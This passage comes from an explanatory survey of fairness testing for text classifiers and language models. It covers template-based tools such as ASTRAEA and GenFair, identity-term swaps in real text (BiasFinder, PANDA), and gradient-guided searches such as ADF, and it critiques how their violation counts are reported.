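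Only the first task is text classification in the usual sense. In a coreference test, the AllenNLP system correctly linked "he" to the farmer in one sentence but failed when the pronoun was "she". In a masked-word test, the language model BERT filled in a blank in a sentence about someone's hometown. It gave "his" a probability of 70% when the person was a doctor and 18% when the person was a nurse.

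#### From random tests to directed ones

In its first phase, ASTRAEA chooses uniformly at random among the alternatives in each rule. It also calculates each word's error rate, which is the share of tests containing that word that end in a violation. In the second phase, it chooses words with probabilities proportional to their error rates. The error rates also help developers find the fault. For one coreference system, 98% of the sentences with "CEO" produced a violation, a much higher rate than for any other occupation.

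Suppose tests with "the CEO" fail 40% of the time and tests with "the cleaner" or "the farmer" fail 10% of the time. Random choice gives an average failure rate of 20%. The second phase picks "the CEO" two thirds of the time and each of the others one sixth of the time, so the rate becomes

0.40 × 2/3 + 0.10 × 1/6 + 0.10 × 1/6 = 30%.

The rate is 1.5 times as high although the system is the same. If all three words had failed equally often, the second phase would not have raised the rate. As with Aequitas, the directed rate partly measures the search, so the first-phase rate is better for comparing systems.

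#### What the tests found

Soremekun and colleagues tested 18 systems, 11 of them sentiment analyzers. They ran 573,200 tests and found 102,536 violations (18%). They report a 1.6-fold increase in the average violation rate across 16 test settings, from 18% in the first phase to 28% in the second. When all the tests are pooled, the rate rises from 13% to 23%.

The totals can count the same fault up to six times. Six of the 16 settings are the same masked-word test with different values of τ, from 0.05 to 0.3, and a gap larger than 0.3 breaks the rule at all of them. These six settings produced 39,205 of the violations. The 11 sentiment systems produced 42,667 violations in 366,898 tests (12%). Their violation rate rose from 8% in the first phase to 16% in the second.

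Most first-phase rates for sentiment were 6% or 7%, whether the tests swapped names, gendered nouns or occupations. The exception was a set of neutral sentences like "I saw Tia in the market", which had a rate of 14%. Kiritchenko and Mohammad also found that gaps tended to be slightly larger in their neutral sentences. In such sentences, as in "Some people are gay", there is little besides the swapped word to affect the prediction.

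Some of the pairs change more than the attribute they are supposed to test. One of ASTRAEA's example tests for racial bias swaps "Tia" for "Mark", which also changes the gender, so a change in the prediction could come from either race or gender. An automatic checker found few grammatical errors in the generated sentences, but human readers rated them less sensible than hand-written ones.

#### Is occupation a protected attribute?

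In January 2021, Google's sentiment service rated "The CEO feels enraged" as negative (−0.7) and "The cleaner feels enraged" as positive (0.6).

Whether a characteristic counts as protected depends on the decision being tested. Anti-discrimination laws seldom list occupation, and a lender has good reason to ask about an applicant's job, but a person's job has no bearing on whether a sentence about them expresses a negative feeling. Occupation may also stand in for gender or class, which gives a tester another reason to include it.

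The question hardly matters for this pair, because "enraged" is negative whoever feels it, so the cleaner's score is wrong. It matters more when there is no obvious right answer, as with BERT's doctors and nurses. A tester who wants equal treatment will object to any gap between "his" and "her", while one who wants the model to match the workforce will accept some gap. Even the second tester would reject the gap BERT produced, since Soremekun and colleagues note that about 44% of US doctors are women. They let the tool's users choose between these standards. The choice has a large effect on the total of 102,536 violations, because nearly half came from tests that swap occupations.

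#### ASTRAEA against CheckList

Soremekun and colleagues also ran CheckList's sentences through six ready-made sentiment systems. The table shows the share of tests that revealed a violation.

| System | ASTRAEA | CheckList |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford CoreNLP | 8% | 5% |
| VaderSentiment | 11% | 4% |
| NLTK-Vader | 10% | 4% |
| Google | 12% | 11% |
| TextBlob, pattern-based version | 8% | 23% |
| TextBlob, naive Bayes version | 8% | 23% |

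ASTRAEA has the higher violation rate for four of the six systems, but at least for Google's service, that rate comes from its directed second phase. Its random phase found violations in 10.7% of tests of Google's service, about the same as CheckList. Which system is worst also depends on the tool, a more serious problem for anyone choosing a system. The TextBlob systems are among the best on ASTRAEA's sentences but by far the worst on CheckList's.

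### GenFair: more varied sentences for language models

*GenFair* (Srinivasan and Abdel, 2025) argues that templates and grammars produce sentences that are too uniform and miss bias against combinations of attributes, such as older women. The tool starts from 15 templates with several attributes each and varies the sentences in three steps. First, it replaces attribute values with those of other groups, such as another ethnicity. Then it intensifies, negates or replaces an attribute, such as changing "financial hardship" to "severe financial hardship". Finally, it moves attributes to their extremes, such as from old to young or from senior to beginner.

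This produced 37,000 sentences, and Srinivasan and Abdel used the first 7,000. They applied eight metamorphic relations, including removing one attribute, removing all of them, swapping them and changing their order. They gave each original sentence and its altered version to a language model. They then used a separate classifier to label the emotional tone of each response, such as happy, sad or angry, and counted a difference in tone as a fault.

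| Source of the sentences | Faults, GPT-4.0 | Faults, LLaMA 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| GenFair | 73% | 69% |
| Templates | 54% | 51% |
| ASTRAEA-style grammar | 39% | 36% |

These figures do not show that GenFair finds more discrimination, because several of its changes alter what the text says. In the example for one relation, a nurse who "is recognized" for good care becomes one who "is not recognized", which should change the tone of a model's response. Another example is meant to replace a single attribute, but it turns a female beginner in severe financial hardship into a male senior engineer in ordinary hardship. A tester who counts every change of tone between such pairs as a fault will count many that are not discrimination.

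The comparison with ASTRAEA is also weaker than it looks, because Srinivasan and Abdel wrote their own generator in ASTRAEA's style, with one basic sentence pattern and none of the original's feedback from earlier violations. Its sentences were much less fluent than those from the other two sources. The paper gives the models' temperature, which controls how much their responses vary from run to run, as 0.7 in one place and 0 in another. At 0.7, some pairs would differ in tone by chance, and the paper has no baseline of repeated identical prompts to show how many.

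### When a rewording changes the result

Seshadri and colleagues tested whether rewording a template changes the gender bias measured in a sentiment classifier. They wrote 40 rewordings of the seven emotional templates in the Equity Evaluation Corpus, keeping the content much the same. For example, "The situation makes [person] feel [emotion]" became "[person] is feeling [emotion] due to the situation". With six of the original templates, the classifier gave sentences about men significantly more positive scores, and with the seventh it showed no significant difference. Of the 40 rewordings, 13 led to a different conclusion from the original template.

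In 12 of those 13, however, the result only changed between significant and not significant, which a small change in the gap can cause. Only one rewording reversed the direction of the bias. This classifier's bias was fairly stable in direction but not in measured size.

Their results for toxicity look more dramatic. On the "I am" and "I hate" template, rewording raised the false-negative measure by 227%, from 1.96 to 6.41. But the original set has only about 100 such sentences, or one harmless and one toxic sentence per term. If a classifier misses a single toxic sentence out of 51, the measure is already

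(1 − 1/51) + 50 × 1/51 = 100/51 ≈ 1.96.

Three or four missed sentences would produce the value after rewording, so the percentage reflects the small number of sentences used in the measure more than it reflects the classifier. Over all five templates, the false-positive measure fell by 25% and the false-negative measure rose by 127%.

The largest swings came in masked-word prediction. With "[person] is [trait]", the model linked 22% of positive traits more strongly to men than to women. The share was 67% with "was" instead of "is", and 6% with "can be described as". *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (2025) similarly reports that one group of templates revealed gender bias in a BERT model for traits such as empathy, while another revealed none. Cutting the list of gendered word pairs from 94 to 7 made much less difference than changing the templates.

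The obvious remedy is to add templates, and *CALM* (2023) proposes a benchmark with a wider variety of them. Variety matters more than quantity here. In *BiasTestGPT* (2023), hand-written templates and sentences generated by ChatGPT sometimes gave very different estimates of the same bias. Using 12 sentences instead of 2 for each combination of words changed the margins of error but left the estimates almost the same.

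With large language models, testers also have to separate the effect of wording from random variation. *BiAxisBias* (2026) gave eight models the same statements in five equivalent wordings, and 17.1% of the models' choices changed at least once. On a smaller set, using three different wordings changed 10.5% of choices on average, while repeating the same wording three times changed 6.3%. More than half of the apparent effect of wording may therefore be random variation.

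Two other recent tests also suggest that rewording changes the size of a measured bias more than its direction. In *BanglaBBQ* (2026), a question-answering test in English and Bangla, GPT-4.1-mini's English bias score ranged from 0.264 to 0.475 over three wordings, but every model's score still showed bias in the direction of the stereotype. The ranking of the models was less stable. One model went from least to most biased in Bangla, although its runs also used different software. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) looked for signs that developers had tuned two models to the exact wording of a published test of bias about places. Neither model showed weaker bias under the original wording. Rewording mainly changed how often GPT-6 Luna refused to answer. In one case, reversing the rating scale raised its refusals from 10% to 61%.

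### What control buys

Defenders of invented sentences can reply that nothing else offers the same control. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) credits the Equity Evaluation Corpus with isolating the effect of the identity term. Ribeiro and colleagues say that writing sentences from scratch lets testers study cases that, in existing data, are rare or mixed up with other factors.

The reply is sound but limited. If swapping "he" for "she" produces a gap in a classifier with stable outputs, that gap is still a valid finding even if a reworded sentence gives a different result. The difference means that the pronoun's effect depends on the surrounding words, which is unsurprising in a model that processes words in context.

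Rewording undermines general claims about a classifier that are based on a set of templates, such as "this system is biased by 0.03" or "this system is fairer than that one". Statistical significance does little to support such claims. The 1,584 gender comparisons in the Equity Evaluation Corpus come from only 11 sentence patterns, so a significant result shows that a gap persists across names and emotion words in those patterns. To learn whether it persists across sentences, a tester needs many patterns and should report how much the result varies between them.

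Sentences built from templates or grammars are not a sample of what people write. Soremekun and colleagues compared ASTRAEA with MT-NLP, an earlier tool that alters existing sentences, on Google's sentiment service. ASTRAEA's random phase found violations in 1,893 of 17,711 tests (10.7%), while MT-NLP had found them in 140 of 30,504 (0.5%). The tools make different swaps, and Google may have changed the service in between, but a twentyfold difference is a good reason not to use the violation rate for invented sentences to predict the rate for real ones.

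## Tests that swap identity terms in real text

A tester can take comments, reviews or posts that people have already written, instead of inventing sentences, and change only the words that refer to a person. The test texts then have the topics, lengths and typing errors of ordinary writing. But a program has to work out which words to change, and it often gets this wrong.

### Swapping names in online comments

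Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, swapped the names of famous people. Their toxicity model gave "I hate Justin Timberlake" a score of 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" a score of 0.69. A sentiment model, with scores from −1 to +1, instead rated the Rihanna sentence as more negative (−0.60 against −0.30).

They drew 1,000 comments from each of four collections: Facebook comments on politicians' posts, Facebook comments on other public figures' posts, Reddit, and the fitness forum Fitocracy. Each comment had at most 50 words and contained a pronoun such as "he" or "her". In every comment, they replaced one pronoun with each name in turn from a list of controversial people, chosen by how often Wikipedia editors had changed their pages. Starting from pronouns avoids the topics people associate with certain names, which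 a search for comments already containing those names would have brought in.

Write f(x) for the score of the original comment and f(xₙ) for its score with name n in place of the pronoun. There are three measures of how much the scores move:

- Score sensitivity, for a single name, is the average of f(xₙ) − f(x) over all comments.
- Score deviation is the standard deviation of one comment's scores across all the names, averaged over comments.
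- Score range is the highest of those scores minus the lowest, averaged over comments.

| Measure | Facebook, politicians | Facebook, public figures | Reddit | Fitocracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, deviation | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| Toxicity, range | 0.107 | 0.118 | 0.107 | 0.103 |
| Sentiment, deviation | 0.070 | 0.083 | 0.072 | 0.071 |
| Sentiment, range | 0.360 | 0.420 | 0.376 | 0.364 |

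The sentiment scale is twice as long as the toxicity scale, so its figures need halving for a fair comparison. Even then, changing the name shifted sentiment scores more than toxicity scores. On Reddit comments, some names raised the toxicity score by more than 0.03 on average and others lowered it by almost 0.02. The names of politicians and actors tended to raise it more than those of musicians and athletes.

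For toxicity, Prabhakaran and colleagues also measured changes in the label. Let A be the set of comments labelled toxic with the pronoun and B the set labelled toxic with a given name. The label distance is

1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, averaged over all names.

The label distance lay between 0.10 and 0.40, depending on the threshold. The researchers take this to mean that roughly 10% to 40% of the comments labelled toxic could flip. The flip rate over all comments is much lower. Suppose that, of 1,000 comments, 50 are toxic with the pronoun, 50 are toxic with the name, and 40 are toxic with both. Then 60 comments are toxic in at least one version and 20 of them flip, so the label distance is 20/60, or about 0.33, but only 2% of all comments flip.

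Names changed the score less in comments that were already very toxic (a correlation of −0.48), yet the label distance stayed high at high thresholds. The same arithmetic probably explains this, since few comments score that high and a handful of label flips makes up a large share of them.

These figures show sensitivity to particular celebrities, which differs from sensitivity to race or gender. A famous name also carries information that a pronoun lacks. Prabhakaran and colleagues give the example of "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi", an asymmetric pair that should get different sentiment scores. They argue that trends across a whole collection of comments still indicate bias if the comments cover varied contexts.

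The method works equally well with identity terms. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) applies it to commercial moderation services, but uses template sentences rather than real text. Averaged over the services, "Being Muslim is fun" scored higher for toxicity than "Being Christian is fun" (0.42 versus 0.36), but "Being Asian is fun" scored lower than "Being White is fun" (0.21 versus 0.33).

### MT-NLP: swapping and inserting words

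*Metamorphic Testing and Certified Mitigation of Fairness Violations in NLP Models* (Ma, Wang and Liu, 2020) presents MT-NLP, a tool that looks for gender bias in existing text. According to Chen and colleagues, it uses language-processing software to find words that refer to people, then changes them by analogy. For example, "man" is to "woman" as "actor" is to "actress", so the tool replaces one with the other.

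It has a second kind of edit for words that have no gendered counterpart. Asyrofi and colleagues give the example of putting "male" in front of "soldiers". The edit makes many more texts testable, because most English nouns for people don't indicate gender.

*FairnessNLP* (Eaton, Ko and Tang, 2021), a student project that reimplemented the test, describes a violation as a difference between the predictions for the original and edited texts. But if the edit inserts "male" before "soldiers", the two texts don't describe different genders, so the prediction may change because of the extra word. Comparing "male soldiers" with "female soldiers" would avoid this.

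Eaton and colleagues' own results suggest that the problem is real. They trained a classifier on 19,166 tweets and found 63 violations when they tested it on the same tweets. The words that caused violations included "masculine" and "feminine", both of which are unusual before a noun like "person". The same classifier had looked almost free of gender bias on the Equity Evaluation Corpus, Kiritchenko and Mohammad's set of template sentences. The results differ partly because they counted flips on the tweets but compared average scores on the templates, and averages can hide flips in opposite directions.

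Ma and colleagues ran their tool on popular models, including commercial ones, and flagged thousands of discriminatory inputs. The number of inputs a tool flags depends heavily on how many texts it tries. According to Soremekun and colleagues, only about 0.5% of the tool's tests on Google's sentiment service found a violation.

### BiasFinder: turning a review into a template

MT-NLP edits words one at a time, which can leave a text inconsistent if it mentions the same person again. BiasFinder, the tool of Asyrofi and colleagues, changes every reference to the person together. For gender, the tool works as follows, shown here on the film review in which Jake becomes Julia:

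1. Named-entity recognition, which marks the names of people, places and so on, identifies "Jake" as a person.
2. Coreference resolution links "Jake", "his" and "He" in one list.
3. The tool keeps the review only if exactly one such list refers to a person and everything in that list is a name, a gendered pronoun or a phrase with a gendered noun.
4. It replaces each item in the list with a blank of the right type, which gives "[name] with all [his/her] knowledge" and "[He/She] enters a mine shaft".
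5. It fills the blanks with 30 common male names from the United States and male pronouns, and then with 30 female names and female pronouns. One of the results has Julia, "her" and "She".
6. It runs the classifier on every version. A male version and a female version with different predicted sentiments form a flipped pair.

The third step discards many usable reviews, but it protects against coreference software's common mistake of splitting the references to one person into two lists. For a reference such as "That guy from 'Blade Runner'", the tool parses the grammar to find the main noun, "guy", and replaces only that.

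To test for bias by country, BiasFinder changes only the person's name and keeps their gender the same, using one male and one female name from each of 26 countries. To test for bias by occupation, it swaps job titles from a list of 79 and adjusts "a" and "an" to match. It also deletes any description in front of the job, since "race car driver" would otherwise become "race car secretary".

#### Results on ten classifiers

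Asyrofi and colleagues took five pretrained language models, including BERT and RoBERTa, and trained each one once on film reviews from IMDB and once on tweets, which gave ten sentiment classifiers. The table shows the average number of flipped gender pairs per classifier.

| Source of the test texts | Templates, reviews | Flipped pairs, reviews | Templates, tweets | Flipped pairs, tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
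| BiasFinder | 3,015 | 8,470 | 1,769 | 24,883 |
| Equity Evaluation Corpus | 140 | 4,588 | 140 | 422 |
| MT-NLP | 95,219 | 906 | 15,150 | 806 |

BiasFinder also found more flipped pairs than the other two on all ten classifiers, and human raters found its texts more fluent than MT-NLP's. Asyrofi and colleagues conclude that BiasFinder is better at exposing gender bias.

However, the counts are a poor guide to how biased the classifiers are, because they depend on how many pairs each method forms. A template with 30 male and 30 female versions gives 30 × 30 = 900 pairs. If one male name receives a different label from all the other names, it produces 30 flipped pairs.

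The comparison changes when flips are measured as a share of pairs. The Equity Evaluation Corpus has 140 × 900 = 126,000 pairs, of which 3.6% flipped for the classifiers trained on reviews and 0.3% for those trained on tweets. BiasFinder's rates depend on a guess about its templates. If each template contains either a name, with 60 versions, or only pronouns, with two, its totals imply that about 0.4% of pairs flipped on reviews and 2.7% on tweets.

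On this estimate, predictions flipped about ten times as often for the invented sentences as for the real film reviews, and about eight times as often for the real tweets as for the invented sentences. A film review usually contains plenty of evidence about the writer's opinion, so one name has little influence, whereas a tweet may contain very little evidence. The invented sentences also differ from the long reviews used to train half of the classifiers.

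The totals for occupation are even more misleading. On reviews, BiasFinder found an average of 144,683 flipped pairs for occupation and 3,363 for country. But it had about five times as many templates for occupation, and 79 jobs form far more pairs than 25 or 26 countries. All 20 published counts for these two attributes are even, which suggests that the tool counted each pair in both orders. If so, 0.16% of the occupation pairs and 0.20% of the country pairs flipped, so the classifiers were about equally sensitive to both.

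Some flips come from texts that are hard to classify whatever name they contain. In one published example, a reviewer calls a film "a piece of crap", complains that it is confusing and ends with "My score: 10". The prediction changed when "Benedetto" and "he" became "Elaisha" and "she". Both versions deserve the same label, so the flip is an error, but a neutral edit might have caused it too. Asyrofi and colleagues did not test neutral edits as a control.

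### PANDA: people rewrite the text

Rule-based programs still make mistakes with English pronouns such as "her", which corresponds to "his" in "her friend" and to "him" in "next to her". *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (Qian, Ross and colleagues, 2022) shows how two of these programs handled a sentence about a woman who "bent over to kiss her friends cheek before sliding in next to her". AugLy produced "him friends cheek" and also changed the last "her" to "him", although that pronoun most naturally refers to the friend. TextFlint left the whole sentence unchanged. Errors like AugLy's can raise the flip rate, because the classifier's prediction can change just because the text is garbled. Unchanged texts lower the rate, because a classifier with stable outputs will give them the same prediction both times.

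Qian and colleagues therefore asked people to do the rewriting. They took text from novels, Wikipedia and several research datasets, and used a list of 785 terms and named-entity recognition to find passages likely to mention a person's gender, race or age. Over five months, 524 crowdworkers marked the relevant words and rewrote the passages to refer to a different group, changing as little else as possible. Their dataset, PANDA, contains 98,583 pairs of original and rewritten passages. About 70% of the rewrites change gender, and the rest are split almost equally between race and age.

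They then trained a language model on the pairs. The model takes a passage, a word from that passage and a target such as "man", and rewrites the passage to match. In the example above, it wrote "his friends cheek" and correctly left the final "her" unchanged. On passages that people had also rewritten, its versions differed from the human ones by an average of 5.2 word edits, compared with 7.9 for AugLy and 9.3 for TextFlint.

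#### Errors that better grammar does not fix

Many words refer to a group only in some contexts. Word lists often omit "black" and "white", as Qian and colleagues note, because they usually refer to colours. This prevents false matches, but the test then misses two of the most common words for race. Human judgement can help distinguish the meanings, but it is sometimes wrong. One crowdworker marked "old" in "plain old pain" as a reference to age, though the worker who rewrote the text sensibly left the phrase unchanged.

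Other words fit only their original context. Asyrofi and colleagues show a review in which BiasFinder changed the "driver of the tour car" to the "secretary of the tour car", which is grammatical but unnatural.

A swap can also make a true statement false. In PANDA, a passage about Queen Victoria's early life becomes one about a King Victor, who never existed, and a passage about a medieval battle between the English and the Scots gains "African American pikemen". Four experts checked 300 of the rewrites, and from this sample Qian and colleagues estimate that 5.7% of the dataset contains a false statement about a marginalised group that could cause offence. Replacing words from a list has the same problem, and *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing* (2022) reports that it preserved facts less well than other ways of making pairs.

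How much a false statement matters depends on the classifier. Mentioning a king who never existed doesn't make a film review more positive or negative. But a classifier that detects misinformation should change its prediction when a true claim becomes false, so Qian and colleagues advise against using their rewrites for misinformation detection.

Under some definitions, only attacks on minority groups count as hate speech, so a hateful comment about women may no longer count as hate speech when "women" is changed to "men". In *Fair Hate Speech Detection through Evaluation of Social Group Counterfactuals*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2020) therefore measure how similar the two versions are in meaning, and require equal predictions only when the meanings are close.

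#### Flip rates after rewriting

Qian and colleagues also used their rewriting model to test classifiers. They took the standard test texts for several tasks, kept those that mention a person's gender, race or age, rewrote each one once and counted how often the classifier's label changed. The widely used model RoBERTa changed its label for 2.6% of texts when classifying sentiment, 6.9% when judging whether a sentence is grammatical and 7.6% when judging whether two questions mean the same thing.

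The sentiment figure comes from very few texts. All the sentiment rates in the paper are multiples of 0.51%, which is what 196 test sentences would produce, so 2.6% would be five flips. That rate describes the risk for a text that mentions one of these attributes. Across all 872 sentences in the test set, five flips would be a rate of only 0.6%.

The rewriting model also corrects spelling and capitalization. A changed prediction may therefore result from these corrections rather than the change of group, especially when the classifier judges grammar. Running the classifier on versions with only the corrections would separate the two effects.

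### How the choice of corpus limits the result

A flip rate on real text can estimate how often a classifier's output would change if the texts it handles were about a different group of people. This is more useful to the people who run the classifier than a flip rate on sentences a tester made up, but the estimate holds only if the tested texts resemble the ones the classifier will handle.

The results above vary widely between text collections. Swapping names changed the outputs of both of Prabhakaran and colleagues' models most in comments on public figures' posts. In the BiasFinder experiment, the classifier built on the Muppet model had the fewest flipped gender pairs of the five on film reviews (5,747) but the most on tweets (51,569), so a comparison on reviews alone would have favored the classifier that did worst on tweets.

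The tools also test only some of the available texts. BiasFinder made only 3,015 gender templates from a dataset of 50,000 reviews, and its filter removes texts that mention several people. The test therefore largely omits comments that compare two people or describe an argument between them, which may be the hardest for a moderation system to classify. Prabhakaran and colleagues left out every comment longer than 50 words.

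Unlike invented sentences, existing text also mentions some groups far more than others. Qian and colleagues cite an estimate that 70% of the gendered sentences in Wikipedia are about men. A test that starts from Wikipedia would therefore mostly put women into sentences written about men, and would show much less about how the classifier treats subjects that come up mainly in writing about women.

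Eaton and colleagues counted violations on the tweets they had used to train the classifier. This may understate how often predictions would change on new tweets, because a classifier is usually most confident about its training examples.

### Newer rewriting tools

Recent tools do more to check that the edited text is still valid. *HInter* (2025) tests language models by changing one attribute or two at once, and it rejects an edited text if the edit has disturbed the grammatical structure of the original. Without this check, developers would have to inspect about ten false errors for every real one. Longer texts and texts with two changes failed the check more often. MT-NLP has no such check, so some of the violations it reports may come from faulty edits. However, the ten-to-one ratio assumes that every rejected text was invalid. The check can also miss invalid texts, because a grammatical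 text can still contain a nonsensical phrase such as "a secretary of a tour car".

Large language models can now write the second version of an input, and they can change more than the identity term. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) uses this method on data records rather than comments. The language model receives a record and a new value for the protected attribute, and it also changes any other field it predicts the attribute would affect. The test then reports the average score gap between the original and altered records.

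This comes closer to counterfactual fairness as Kusner and colleagues define it, where changing a person's race would also change things that race influences, such as the colour of their car. With text, the same approach could turn "Christians go to church" into "Jews go to temple", which a word list can do only if it also pairs "church" with "temple".

However, the language model receives no rules about which attributes affect others, so it relies on its own knowledge. If it lowers a person's income whenever it changes "male" to "female", the resulting gap combines the classifier's response to gender with its response to income. The size of the income change depends on the language model's assumptions about women. The procedure also drops any record that the language model fails to turn into a valid second version. If those failures are more common for some groups than for others, the average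 mainly describes the groups whose records the language model rewrites successfully more often.

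## Algorithms that search for inputs that flip

When Zhang, Wang and colleagues swapped the identity terms in ordinary online comments, between 88% and 98% of the comments kept the same label regardless of the term used. A search algorithm starts from comments that pass this test. It changes the other words identically in both versions of a comment until the classifier labels them differently. The two final texts still differ only in their identity terms, but they were generated by the algorithm rather than written by a person.

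Researchers built the best-known of these algorithms between 2019 and 2022 and tested them on classifiers far smaller than today's language models. They wanted to find many inputs that flip, mainly to retrain the classifier on them, but the large numbers also make the results easy to misread.

### Symbolic generation, a predecessor for tables

Aequitas looked for discriminatory records by sampling at random and then making small changes. In 2019 Aggarwal and colleagues proposed a more systematic method, symbolic generation. Suppose a lender's model has rejected an applicant. The tool makes many small variations of the application, collects the model's decisions, and fits a decision tree that imitates the model for similar applications. The applicant's path through the tree is a list of conditions, such as "income below 30,000" and "more than two existing loans". The tool reverses one condition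 and uses a constraint solver to produce a record that satisfies the new list. That record takes a different path through the tree, so repeating the step covers the possibilities systematically. For each new record, the tool changes the protected field and checks whether the decision changes.

This solver-based method doesn't carry over to text. A neural network receives each word as an embedding of perhaps 50 numbers, and a solver could easily return 50 numbers that match no word in the language. The method is also slow. On tabular data, Zhang, Wang and colleagues' algorithm produced the same number of discriminatory records in about 15% of the time.

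### ADF, step by step

That algorithm is Adversarial Discrimination Finder (ADF). It uses the classifier's gradients, with one slope for each number in a word's embedding, to decide which word to change. ADF searches in two stages, and the first stage works like this:

1. Take a seed text with an identity term and replace the term with every other value on the list. For "country", that means 159 replacements. If any of them changes the label, the text is already discriminatory and the first stage is over for that text.
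2. Otherwise, keep the replacement whose output differs most from the original's. The result is a pair, x and x′, with the same label but the largest available score gap.
3. Compute the gradients for both texts. For each neutral word, subtract one gradient from the other and take the largest absolute difference, max |gᵢ − gᵢ′|. Choose the word for which this is highest.
4. Look up the ten words whose embeddings are most similar to the chosen word's, and pick the one that best follows the direction of the gradient.
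5. Put the new word into the text and return to step 1. Give up after ten rounds.

The algorithm needs the gradients of both texts because a flip requires their scores to fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Suppose x scores 0.30, x′ scores 0.36 and the threshold is 0.5. A replacement that adds 0.25 to both scores gets both texts labelled toxic, so there is no flip. A replacement that adds 0.05 to the first score and 0.20 to the second gives 0.35 and 0.56, so only x′ is labelled toxic. A word with very different gradients in the two texts is a good candidate for the second kind of replacement. In the experiments, using both gradients produced about 22% more discriminatory texts than a standard attack that uses only one.

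In the second stage, ADF tries up to 1,000 variants of each discriminatory text found in the data or in the first stage. The aim now is to keep the two outputs on opposite sides of the threshold, so the algorithm favors neutral words with small gradients in both texts. It replaces each chosen word with a random one of its ten most similar words and keeps the variant if its label still depends on the identity term.

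### "Jews" becomes "Gypsies"

Zhang, Wang and colleagues illustrate the search with a Wikipedia comment whose writer complains that a list of words only helps racists, and that "many of the terms related to Jews and African Americans" are made up. To test ethnicity, ADF replaces "African" with every other ethnicity on its list. None of the replacements changes the label, but "Latino" has the largest effect on the output.

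Next, ADF compares the two gradients and picks "Jews" as the neutral word to change. The ten most similar words are "Jewish", "Christians", "Nazis", "Catholics", "Muslims", "Arabs", "Jew", "Germans", "Gypsies" and "Orthodox". ADF chooses "Gypsies", and the altered comment is discriminatory. In the second stage, it changes "many" to "several", and the new version is discriminatory too.

Both "Jews" and its replacement, "Gypsies", are identity terms, and many Roma people find the latter offensive. ADF protects only the words on the list for the attribute under test, and "Jews" was evidently not on the list for ethnicity. The flip is still an error by the classifier, because both texts in the final pair contain "Gypsies" and both condemn racism. But the search changed which groups the comment is about, and a toxicity classifier may well respond to that. The classifier was inconsistent on the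 comment about Roma people and African Americans, but the original comment about Jews and African Americans passed the test.

The list of ten also shows how loose ADF's synonyms are. Word embeddings put words close together if they occur in similar contexts, which is how "Nazis" became a substitute for "Jews". Zhang, Wang and colleagues checked the validity of their texts only with automatic measures of similarity. The texts scored well because they differed from the originals in about three words on average, out of roughly 80 in a typical comment, and a comment in which "Nazis" replaced "Jews" would score well for the same reason.

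Both problems have partial remedies. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues used a language model to propose replacements that fit the context. When testing gendered pairs such as "he" and "she", they also used a blocklist to avoid adding other gendered words. Human raters scored a sample of the altered sentences 3.63 out of 5 for naturalness on average, compared with 3.87 for the originals. A blocklist of all identity terms, not only those for one attribute, would have stopped ADF from choosing "Gypsies".

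### 162 comments and 145,481 flips

The text experiments used two collections of comments labelled for toxicity, about 127,000 from Wikipedia and 313,000 from a public competition run by Jigsaw and Google. On each collection, Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained an LSTM and a GRU, two kinds of recurrent network, which read a text word by word and keep a running summary of what they have read. They tested each network for discrimination by country, ethnicity, race and religion, which makes 16 settings.

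The networks were small, with three layers of ten units, and may not have been good classifiers. Their accuracy on the Wikipedia comments was 89.9% and 90.7%. If 9.6% of the comments were toxic, as in Dixon and colleagues' Wikipedia data, labeling every comment non-toxic would have been 90.4% accurate.

The table gives the results for the LSTM trained on Wikipedia comments.

| Attribute | Seed comments | Discriminatory as written | Added by the first stage | Total after the second stage |
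|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 1,000 | 31 (3.1%) | 131 | 145,481 |
| Ethnicity | 1,000 | 117 (11.7%) | 166 | 261,746 |
| Race | 450 | 24 (5.3%) | 95 | 107,678 |
| Religion | 358 | 29 (8.1%) | 64 | 86,350 |

Across the 16 settings, between 2.2% and 11.7% of the seed comments were discriminatory before ADF altered any neutral words. These percentages are the closest to a rate for ordinary comments, although they use the any-swap rule, which inflates the rate for long lists.

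The totals in the last column depend partly on how many variants the search was allowed to try. For country, ADF started from 31 + 131 = 162 discriminatory comments and tried up to 1,000 variants of each, so it could produce at most 162,000. Of the distinct variants it made, 92.1% were discriminatory. With the same classifier, a limit of 100 variants per comment would have given a total of about 15,000, and a limit of 10,000 might have given well over a million.

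The 145,481 texts are all variations on 162 comments, so they are not separate pieces of evidence. Many of the variations are as slight as changing "many" to "several". Replacing a word at random usually doesn't undo a flip. A simpler version of the search, which ignored the gradients and replaced words at random, still kept 80.6% of its variants when the protected attribute was country.

The first-stage count also depends on the search method. With the same LSTM and 1,000 starting comments, random replacement added 29 discriminatory texts for country, standard ADF added 131, and a more thorough version of ADF, which considers every neutral word and all ten of its substitutes in each round, added 401. These counts equal 3%, 14% and 41% of the 969 comments that had passed.

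Comparing totals can reverse a ranking. For religion, 8.1% of the comments were discriminatory as written, more than twice the share for country. But the total for country was about 59,000 higher, mainly because the researchers had 1,000 comments that mentioned a country and only 358 that mentioned a religion.

#### A check on tables

Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared the search directly with random sampling only for tables, because a random combination of field values is still a readable record, unlike a random string of words. They trained networks to predict income from census data, creditworthiness from German credit data, and whether a bank's customers would take up an offer.

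| Data and attribute | Discriminatory share of random records | Discriminatory share of ADF's records | Number ADF found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census, gender | 3.14% | 18.4% | 47,644 |
| Census, race | 9.75% | 40.4% | 139,179 |
| Census, age | 10.88% | 52.3% | 256,980 |
| Bank, age | 4.60% | 52.1% | 364,758 |
| Credit, gender | 7.68% | 23.5% | 73,497 |
| Credit, age | 27.93% | 58.7% | 233,664 |

For gender in the census data, the share of discriminatory records is almost six times as high in the search as in random sampling. For age, random sampling suggests that the census network discriminates more than twice as often as the bank network, but ADF found about 42% more discriminatory records for the bank network. Even the random figures do not describe real applicants, because many random combinations of age, job and marital status would be rare or impossible.

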